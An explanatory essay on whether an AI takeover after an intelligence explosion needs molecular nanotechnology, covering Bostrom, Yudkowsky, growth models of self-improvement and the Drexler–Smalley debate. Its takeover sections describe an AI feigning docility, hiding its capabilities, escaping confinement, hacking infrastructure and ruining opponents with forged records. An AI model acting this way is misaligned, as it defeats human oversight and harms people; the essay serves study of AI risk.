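# Whether an Intelligence Explosion Needs Nanotechnology, or Could Proceed Through Automated Infrastructure and Human Institutions

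## What the question asks

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate. Writers on AI risk have long asked how a system produced this way, with aims of its own, could gain power over the physical world. In many of their accounts, it invents molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of using molecular machines to build other machines with atomic precision. Others argue that it wouldn't need to. As software comes to run power, transport, factories, payments and records, they say, an AI could act through those systems and the institutions that depend on them, and could disable its opponents through legal, financial, reputational or medical pressure. Critics dismiss these routes as film plots and say a fast-improving system would have no use for them.

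Versions of the rival view are not new. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a forum post whose title uses slang for very fast self-improvement, describes an AI that stops growing early but may still seize cars, satellites and factories. It is hard to judge between the two sides partly because "needs nanotechnology" can refer to several steps on the way to power, and people who disagree about one step may agree about the rest.

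### Good's argument

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than itself, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to an article Good wrote in 1959, and quotes Turing's 1951 remark that at some stage we should expect the machines "to take control".

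Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations leave out this condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper give it in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Good's premises are about designing the improved machine, and leave open who would build it, out of what, and how quickly.

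They also leave open how much better each new machine would be. A machine could design a better one and still run into diminishing returns, though Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the argument as a question about returns on reinvestment and compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, the outcome depends on how many further neutrons each neutron releases on average. If the number is below one, the reaction dies out; if it is slightly above one, the reaction grows steadily; if it is far above one, the pile explodes. The corresponding number for AI is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and nobody has measured it.

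The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the turning point at what he called the crossover, where a system contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world together. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gives a simple model. Suppose that a constant effort from outside, *c*, has been doubling the system's capability, *I*, every 18 months, and that further progress gets easier in proportion as capability rises. Once the system adds its own effort to that of the humans, capability follows

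dI/dt = (c + I) · I

The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Bostrom offers this as an illustration only. The curve reaches infinity at 18 months, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that progress gets easier. If the difficulty stays constant and the AI does all the work, the same loop gives ordinary exponential growth. The equation does not specify whether the gains come from better algorithms or from more chips. A software feedback loop is one in which only algorithms improve while the stock of chips stays fixed.

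Usage of the term "intelligence explosion" varies. Yudkowsky separates it from a general economic speedup, which could happen without any machine smarter than a human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, covers the wider consequences of AI replacing human research labour and compressing decades of progress into years or months. AI takeover is one of the challenges it covers. An industrial explosion, by contrast, is fast growth in physical production once robots and factories can build more robots and factories. An intelligence explosion might lead to one, but that would require physical construction as well as better algorithms.

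### Nanotechnology, takeover and strategic advantage

Molecular nanotechnology is much narrower than the "nanotechnology" that research budgets fund. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy traces the concept to Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. It notes that carbon nanotubes and folded DNA count as nanotechnology in the broad sense, though neither provides a programmable way to manufacture large objects. The Foresight Institute's *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies* defines an assembler as a general-purpose device that guides chemical reactions by positioning molecules, and a replicator as a system that can copy itself when it has raw materials and energy. Replication appeals to writers of takeover scenarios because a microscopic system could grow into an industry. Whether anyone could build such machines is disputed.

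Nanotechnology has no sharp definition, and the choice of definition affects the argument. Showing that an AI needs nanotechnology is much easier if the term includes engineered microbes than if it covers only hard, factory-like machinery.

In this debate, a takeover means that an AI system, or several acting together, gains control that humans cannot reverse. It need not involve killing anyone. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to prevail over all opposition combined. Bostrom defines it as a level of advantages sufficient to "achieve complete world domination". As he points out, a project or a system might hold such a lead and never use it. A takeover might also happen without one, if humans handed over control piece by piece to systems that could never have won it in a contest.

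The institutional route means gaining power through companies, courts, banks, hospitals, media and governments, with no new physical technology. Targeted pressure is the part of this route that disables chosen opponents, such as by prosecuting them, freezing their accounts, ruining their reputations or falsifying their medical records. The argument about targeted pressure seems to have no standard statement or single author, so its defenders may have quite different versions in mind.

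### Bostrom's four phases and six capabilities

Bostrom's account of a takeover has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself but relies on human programmers for most of the work. In the second, the self-improvement phase, it becomes better at AI design than they are, and an intelligence explosion follows. In the third, covert preparation, the system makes a long-range plan and hides how capable it has become, perhaps by pretending to be docile. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades someone to connect it or escapes through a security flaw. To act in the physical world, it might hack robotic arms and automated laboratories, recruit human helpers, or pay for services with money it has made online.

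The system acts openly once it is strong enough to do without secrecy. Bostrom suggests that it might start by attacking humanity with a weapon it has designed and spread in advance. His most vivid examples are nanofactories that produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots all over the globe at once. A few lines later, he briefly describes another possibility, which contains much of the rival view. A superintelligence might hijack political processes, manipulate financial markets, bias the flow of information or hack weapons that humans have already built. It would then need no new weapons technology, although he thinks these methods may be slower.

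He also lists six "superpowers", capabilities that could yield power. The middle column below gives uses from his list, and the last column gives a judgement about what each requires.

| Capability | What it could bring | Does it need new physical technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Further self-improvement | No, as far as better software or more of today's hardware will carry it |
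| Strategizing | Distant goals; victory over intelligent opponents | No |
| Social manipulation | Human recruits; release from confinement; influence over states and organisations | No |
| Hacking | Stolen computing power and money; control of infrastructure and military robots | No, but it reaches only machines that already exist |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance, space colonisation | Yes, new technology is its product |
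| Economic productivity | Wealth, and with it influence, services and hardware | No, but it buys only what somebody can supply |

Five of the six can operate on code, people, money and existing machines. The six also differ in how hard they are to possess. Bostrom measures skill at strategizing, manipulation and hacking against the rivals, targets and security experts whom the system faces. His standard for intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity is much higher, since the system must substantially exceed the rest of global civilisation combined. An AI that worked through institutions would rely mostly on the first three. This somewhat favours the rival view, although controlling a government is much harder than outwitting one official.

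One capability can also lead to another. A system good at improving its own intelligence could acquire the skills it lacks, and one good only at planning could arrange for human researchers to improve it. An AI might therefore start by using money and persuasion and develop nanotechnology later, which would make the institutional route a stage on the way to the standard story.

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asks what follows if an elephant and a mouse are the better comparison, and points out that the long growth of brains before humans appeared brought no such dominance. Bostrom does not really answer this objection with his list, because he defines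 the capabilities by the tasks they accomplish. A system with the hacking superpower can by definition take over computers, but a system that has become very good at AI research might not have that superpower. Davis's objection applies to the whole list, including both nanotechnology and courtroom intrigue, so it does not help anyone choose between them.

### Four claims in one

Someone who thinks that an AI takeover after an intelligence explosion depends on nanotechnology may mean any of the following:

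1. An AI needs nanotechnology to improve itself.
2. An AI needs nanotechnology to overcome human opposition.
3. An AI needs nanotechnology to survive without human labour.
4. An AI needs nanotechnology for all this to happen quickly or unseen.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. Yudkowsky, whose scenarios did much to link nanotechnology to the subject, rejects the claim about self-improvement. In his 2013 sketch of a fast takeoff, the AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing servers, and does not need to build chip factories first. It turns to molecular machines only when those gains run out.

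Overcoming opposition and surviving without people are also different tasks. An AI might control a large state's drones, police records and payment system. Someone could believe that it would defeat any resistance with these alone, but that it would fail soon afterwards without the people who repair power lines and run chip plants, because only self-copying molecular machines could replace them in time. Such an AI would lack self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems to power, repair and replace their hardware without human labour.

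*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* disagrees with that imagined person about survival but concedes much about speed. An AI that intends to rule a world without humans needs machinery that runs without them, but conventional robots could in principle do the job. The essay estimates that building them would take perhaps a year, in plain view of anyone who wanted to bomb them, while nanotechnology would take weeks and be nearly invisible. It also notes that an AI could rule without robots or nanotechnology if it kept humans alive and subjugated them. The claim about survival therefore matters only for an AI that cannot count on human workers, whether they are willing, coerced or unaware of whom they work for.

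Even the claim about speed and secrecy is two claims. In 2014 the post *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* asked readers, on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for routes to power that relied little on advanced nanotechnology. One reply proposed that an AI could run a very successful business, acquire its resources lawfully and make itself invaluable to the public before anyone understood what it was. Such a takeover would be hidden but, as the writer granted, slow. A person who found it plausible could therefore deny that secrecy requires nanotechnology and still think that speed does.

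### Necessary, sufficient, or most likely

The dispute also depends on how strong a link people claim between nanotechnology and the result. The strongest claim is that nanotechnology is necessary, and a single workable alternative would refute it, even an improbable one. But that alternative must be sufficient for the same result, alone or combined with other means. An example in which a forged record ruins one critic does not show that forged records could give an AI irreversible control. People who call nanotechnology unnecessary therefore have to describe a complete route to the same result.

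Whether nanotechnology would be sufficient is a separate question, and a less contested one among people who accept that it can exist. Bostrom argues that an agent with an assembler and no intelligent opposition could overcome any natural obstacle to its survival and develop every other technology it wanted. Someone who accepts this argument can still doubt that such an assembler is possible, or hold that control of enough governments would also be sufficient.

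Identifying "the most likely means" requires a comparison, and this is the part of the question where evidence about the world matters most: how feasible molecular machines are, how much of the economy runs on software, and how often people notice when something goes wrong. The essay on robotic infrastructure denies that nanotechnology is necessary but calls it the best candidate, and these claims are consistent. The critics' complaint about film plots is also mostly comparative. They argue that a fast-improving system would bypass courts and banks, which is a prediction about the route it would take. That prediction could be right even if the slower routes would also have worked.

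## Whether self-improvement itself needs nanotechnology

People have improved AI for decades without molecular nanotechnology, by writing better algorithms, gathering better data, designing better chips and building more of them. An AI would need nanotechnology to improve itself only if these methods stopped producing improvements, permanently or for a long time, before it became far more intelligent than people. Whether that would happen depends on which methods the AI would use and what it would have to build for each.

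### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, data and the techniques that developers apply after training. In the chip technology loop, AI systems take over research and design at companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, and existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run new factories, so the number of chips grows as well. Forethought expects the loops to start in this order and overlap. It calls an explosion that needs all three "full-stack".

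| Loop | Physical input | Delay in each round | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Existing chips and electricity | About three months to train a new model, less for later adjustments | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Physical experiments, refitted factories, a fresh stock of chips | Many months | About 65% | About a millionfold |
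| Chip production | Mines, transport, robots, new factories | Years | About 80% | About 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

The last three columns give Forethought's estimates, which it calls very rough. The percentages are for each loop by itself, once AI does all the work in it, and exclude obstacles such as regulation and war. The last column measures "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

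Nothing in the second column is molecular nanotechnology. Even the full-stack explosion relies on conventional robots and factories. So someone who doubts the software loop can still expect an intelligence explosion, though a slower and much more conspicuous one. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software and chip design together are not enough to make progress accelerate. A full-stack explosion then begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and accelerates only as robots and factories multiply.

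How long each improvement takes matters as much as how large it is. Yudkowsky compared AI to the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in it led to 1.0006 others on average, but the output took two minutes to double because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Software improvements are like the prompt neutrons, and new chip factories are like the late ones. Yudkowsky makes the same point about investment, where a hundredfold return in a year is far worse than a 1.001-fold return in an hour. Reinvested every hour, the hourly return grows to more than 6,000-fold over the year. An AI that could choose would use up the quick software gains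 before waiting for anyone to build a factory.

He thinks there are many such gains partly because of how human intelligence evolved. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it got from *Australopithecus* to modern humans without each step taking ten times as long as the last. Our brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he thinks most of the difference between the species lies in better algorithms. This is some reason to expect room for improvement above the human level. But the argument relies on a single lineage, and he calls his own short version of it "incredibly oversimplified", so data on AI research itself should count for more.

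### The software loop on a fixed stock of chips

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, model the software loop with an equation from the economics of innovation. Let *A* be the level of software and *R* the amount of research effort. The proportional growth rate of software is

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well research scales. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

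While humans do the research, *R* grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, *R* depends on *A*. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*, and

growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

Each improvement speeds up the next if λ is larger than β, but progress slows down if β is larger. Researchers usually state the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β. Over the long run, *r* is also the number of times that software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Bostrom's equation for growth after the crossover sets β to zero, so further doublings never become harder, which is why it produces explosive growth so readily.

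Suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of software takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, then β is 0.5, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, times as long as the one before. The doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months and so on, and the infinite series sums to about 41 months. Software is a thousand times better by month 40. If *r* is 0.8, then β is 1.25, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last, and the same thousandfold gain takes nearly 25 years. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months and the gain takes ten years. The stock of chips is the same in all three cases, so the difference between an explosion and a slowdown here comes from how fast improvements get harder to find.

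Taken literally, the first case has software becoming infinitely good in month 41, but the model fails some time before that. The fifth doubling takes three months, about as long as a training run for a leading model now, and the tenth would take 16 days. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation assumes every small gain feeds back at once, whereas an AI has to finish a round of improvement before the result can help with the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that, however much each round adds, capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

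Each round of self-improvement seems bound to take some minimum time, so Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced human researchers, settle into a fast exponential, and then level off near some ceiling. Even with this delay, if the shortest possible round took a month and doubled the quality of software, software would be about a thousand times better after ten months.

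Another of Ord's reservations is that *A* measures efficiency in most of these models, so they describe a growing quantity of AI labour but leave out any growth in how intelligent each system is. He regards them as something of a lower bound because the AI could also work on increasing its intelligence.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can yet observe fully automated AI research, so estimates of *r* come from research done by humans. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing in them. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration, but only the last of the 90% intervals (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21) lies wholly above 1. Forethought estimates *r* at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Google DeepMind's *An Approach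 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws on earlier data about software research in general and finds that the returns may be high enough for runaway growth, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were right. They average the estimates across subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume a first doubling of 4.5 months. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

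A λ of 1.40 is strange, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. In the standard theory, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same *r* lengthens the forecast from 17 months to about 23, so the forecast doesn't depend much on λ. But the high figure may be a sign that some of the progress attributed to researchers came from somewhere else. Chan and colleagues point to computing power as a likely source, since it grew rapidly over the same years and some inventions bring large gains only when there is a lot of it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one of these. If so, *r* would be lower than the historical figure when the stock of chips is fixed.

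The estimates may also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training. They also assume that a better AI researcher is worth a proportionally larger number of ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) quantify this uncertainty in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by running many simulations with different values for the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress happened in one year or less, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress did. These figures are only as reliable as the ranges chosen for the inputs. They also assume that the computing power for experiments stays constant while the supply of AI researchers grows with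 the software, and many economists think that fixed computing power would stall the self-improvement loop.

### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Millions of AI systems sharing the chips that a few thousand people use now might produce far more ideas than they could test. If so, the software loop would stall until somebody made more chips, and a very fast way of making them would look necessary after all.

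The question is how far thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce experiments by designing and choosing them better. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, and how the laboratories changed their mix of the two shows how easily one can replace the other.

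Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two models. In their basic model, σ is 2.58, so researchers' thought can easily replace computing power. Their other model counts how many experiments a laboratory can run at nearly the size of its largest models. As those models have grown, each such experiment has come to need more computing power. This model puts σ at about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. With a high σ, the condition for an explosion is still that *r* exceeds 1. With σ below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

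The data are too limited to choose between the models, with only 27 observations, one for each laboratory in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this is nearly the same as assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

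One reply to the objection is that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, and AI systems might learn to do it better. A second is that some algorithmic progress needs no experiments. A third is that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, so both inputs grow together and the condition is again that *r* exceeds 1. The third reply fails if useful experiments have to grow in scale with the newest models, because better software then makes both the models and the experiments more demanding. Chan and colleagues think the evidence does not settle whether experiments have to grow in this way.

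Even a real bottleneck might allow a large burst of progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example where σ is about 0.83, so that thought and computing power limit each other only mildly. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about thirtyfold, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. (If thought and computing power carry equal weight, the formula gives a ceiling of 2^5, or 32.) That pace would not last, because research effort could rise no further while improvements kept getting harder to find. If σ were near zero, there would be hardly any burst.

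If the objection is right, self-improvement needs more chips. Conventional factories make chips, and AI companies buy more of them every year. Self-improvement would need nanotechnology only if those factories could not expand fast enough, which is a claim about how fast an AI can improve itself rather than whether it can.

### How much AI research AI does in 2026

The growth model applies once AI systems do all the research, but the self-improvement loop can start before that. Planned Obsolescence, a blog, argued when GPT-4 was the leading model that researchers hand over whatever tasks current systems can do, which helps them build the next systems, which can take on more. The evidence then was anecdotal, such as one researcher who put off coding for six hours because ChatGPT was down.

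Much more evidence is available now. According to figures from the laboratories, compiled by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports using AI in almost every part of the company, including to train and evaluate future models. In a September post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of its researchers' spending on coding agents. The median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

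Code and spending are inputs, and they can grow much faster than progress. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement, describes an eightfold rise in code output per person at Anthropic, but nobody has shown that its models improve eight times as fast. Results on research tasks are more direct evidence, and they are mixed. AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety, and one automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. But OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days.

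The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. This length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, AI will manage research projects of several months by mid-2028. Ord cautions that even an infinite score would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR tests. METR (2026) treats self-improvement as an open forecasting problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by two METR researchers and seven other economists, models when AI might speed up its own development. Citing that paper, Chan and colleagues say that the gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion but that newer systems are probably getting close.

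Good's account of an intelligence explosion started from a machine that surpasses people at everything. Yudkowsky thought far less would be enough, since an AI could be excellent at computer science and still poor at manipulating people. He guessed that an explosion could start with a system somewhere between an improved version of the programs that optimise other programs and a fast, parallel copy of the mathematician John von Neumann. The systems of 2026 are well inside that range, and no explosion has followed so far. In an interview with Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause one, though he finds the possibility credible.

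AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, and they run on chips made in ordinary factories. Self-improvement can therefore begin without nanotechnology.

### Computing power for a superintelligence

A weaker version of the claim is that self-improvement can begin on ordinary chips but needs nanotechnology to finish. Yudkowsky's scenario is consistent with this. Once his AI has molecular machines, it uses them to build much faster processors, and it "probably" becomes superintelligent then if it isn't already.

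Existing chips can run a great deal of AI labour. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models produce) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Chan and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They assume that an AI at the level of a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models do.

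Having twenty million good researchers is different from having one mind far beyond any of them, which depends more on how much software can still improve. Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts will take about 10^29 operations to train. A person learns with about 10^24, so software could become 100,000 times more efficient just by matching the brain. Forethought estimates a further ten-millionfold improvement beyond that, with very wide uncertainty. The 100,000-fold estimate is much firmer because humans already learn that efficiently.

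Molecular manufacturing might make a difference in hardware. Forethought thinks that the present kind of chip could improve about a hundredfold, and that technology close to the physical limit on energy efficiency could bring a millionfold improvement. Machines that place individual atoms might help achieve the gains that today's kind of chip can't. They might also speed up production. As an example of how quickly a stock of computing hardware could double, Forethought gives the fruit fly, whose numbers, brains included, can double in days, though it acknowledges that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. A chip industry that grew at anything like that rate would be close to what Drexler had in mind. Nanotechnology could therefore raise the limit on an intelligence explosion, and perhaps help an AI reach it sooner.

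An AI's progress might also stall for reasons that faster processors would do little to fix, however those processors were made. Ord lists several things that could halt an explosion early, including the limits of neural networks as a method and a lack of training data. Much recent progress has come in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. In fields without such checks, even unlimited computing power might not be enough for current kinds of AI. Biology, for example, may continue to depend on slow and expensive experiments.

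The weaker claim also has a problem with the order of events. If an AI needs molecular machines to become superintelligent, then it or somebody else has to develop them first, without superintelligence. Yudkowsky relies on the software gains to make this possible. But many people doubt that anything short of a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology, and if they are right, nanotechnology can't be a prerequisite for superintelligence.

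## Why nanotechnology became the standard example, and whether it is feasible

A program that has just become far more intelligent than people still needs machines to act on the physical world. People own the machines it might use, and most of those machines work at human speed. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, argued that this need not delay it for long. In his example, the AI learns to predict how chains of amino acids fold into proteins well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. It has these proteins made to order. They form a crude machine that follows instructions and builds better tools, which build still better ones, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. He suggested this might take about a week once the AI had solved protein folding. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience that week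 as nearly 20,000 years, so he expected it to find a better plan than his.

Later versions begin the same way but end differently. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, the final product is "diamondoid bacteria". These microscopic machines, made of diamond-like material, copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once.

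The most recent version is *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online material for the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It relies more on biology. Algae are already solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day, and ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, will build almost any protein they have instructions for. Evolution could reach only designs that were useful at every step, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect a designer who can plan ahead to do much better. But the book's takeover story leaves out this kind of manufacturing, and they write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book".

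### Turchin's five reasons

Alexey Turchin, who wrote the essay on robotic infrastructure, lists five reasons why an AI that wanted to kill everyone would seem to need nanotechnology: concealment, speed of attack, independence from humans, speed of construction, and more computing power.

Only independence from humans is strictly necessary for such an AI, and, as the essay concedes, conventional robots could provide it.

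Nanotechnology would improve an AI's chances because it would be faster to build and harder to find and bomb than robot factories. But the AI would need it only if people would recognise the factories as a threat and manage to stop them. They might well welcome the factories instead because they were profitable. Nanotechnology could also let the AI kill everyone at once, leaving nobody to strike back at its data centres, but the AI could take longer if its opponents were disorganised or could not find its hardware.

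Turchin argues that if the first AI doesn't gain a large advantage in computing power, others will soon be as intelligent. This is a reason for it to want better hardware quickly, but it might also keep its lead by sabotaging its rivals, or reach an agreement with them.

So the other four reasons are conveniences, and how much they matter depends on how alert and capable the opposition is. They also suggest defences. Turchin mentions shutting down the laboratories that make DNA to order and developing ways to detect molecular machines.

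### Drexler's factory and Smalley's objections

The physical argument for molecular nanotechnology rests mainly on *Nanosystems* (1992), which Drexler based on his doctoral thesis. Its central idea is mechanosynthesis, the forming of chemical bonds by moving reactive molecules into chosen positions, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas. The mature system Drexler proposes is a desktop factory in which tiny conveyors and arms join simple molecules into small parts, and larger arms join those into larger parts.

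*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists the performance that Drexler calculated. Each device would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a small atom, and perform more than a million operations a second. The factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, and could double its own productive equipment in the same time. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each operation adds one atom, building it in 10,000 seconds would take about five quadrillion devices working at once. Nobody could make that many one by one, so the design depends on machines that build more machines.

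Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, thought such assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains an exchange of letters between the two men. Smalley had raised two objections. The first was that an assembler would have to control several atoms during each reaction, and fingers made of atoms would be too big for enough of them to fit. The second was that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

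Drexler replied that his designs, like enzymes and ribosomes, have no such fingers. The atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to hold the molecule and bring it to the right place.

Smalley objected that enzymes work in water and cannot make silicon, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. He asked what chemistry, if any, Drexler had in mind that was as precise as an enzyme's but worked without water. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning arms would take the place of the liquid and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were needed. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the position, the molecules or the target. Smalley wrote back that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected the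 reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

By the end, the disagreement was mostly about how many reactions a machine can control by position alone, which only experiments could settle. The US National Research Council took much the same view in its 2006 review. According to GiveWell, the council's committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but did not think anyone could reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency of such systems. It recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature.

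Even if Drexler is right about factories, Yudkowsky's scenario also needs machines that can replicate outdoors. Drexler told Smalley that his nanofactories contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". A machine that operates outdoors has to collect and purify its own materials, and air and moisture would ruin many of the reactive tools that work in a vacuum. Drexler believes that free-living replicators are possible in principle, though only by deliberate design, but he is less certain of his analysis of small mobile assemblers than of his analysis of factories.

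### Attempts to build with single atoms

In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, investigated what became of the attempt to carry out Drexler's programme in diamond. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began collaborating to build a nanofactory in the early 2000s. They planned to place atoms by mechanical force, then assemble complex structures, run many assemblers in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023.

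Nearly all of their published work was theoretical. In one study, they simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. The carbon bonds easily to the surface but stays bonded to the tool, and either bond may break when the tool pulls back. In the calculations, energy slightly favoured the carbon leaving with the tool, which is an example of Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. When germanium atoms held the carbon, the tool failed to deposit it in four out of five simulated attempts. In a later simulation by the collaboration, the tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

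Only one experimental group took part, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at Nottingham. It spent ten months on diamond, obtained a few poor images of the surface and switched to silicon. Diamond is so hard that it damages the microscope's tip, and each time this happened the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, restore it and move it back. The simulations could not reveal obstacles of this sort. At the current rate of research, titotal guessed, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all, and probably would not be made of diamond. Moriarty said that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe.

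Later experiments have made part of this assessment out of date. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface, and experimenters have little control over which atoms are at the end of the tip. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduced a technique that instead uses a flat silicon crystal as the probe and tall molecules standing on the opposite surface as the tips. Each molecule can react with a chosen site on the crystal, and the experimenters then move to an unused molecule.

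At CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used this technique to place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). They covered the silicon with hydrogen, then removed the hydrogen only where they wanted carbon. Placing a single pair worked in 184 of 197 attempts, and the other steps they measured worked 84–97% of the time. They drew an X from 18 carbon atoms. They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a previously unreported four-carbon chain. The tool is a cage-shaped molecule that holds its carbon through a germanium atom, much like the one that Freitas and Merkle, who are co-authors, had simulated for diamond.

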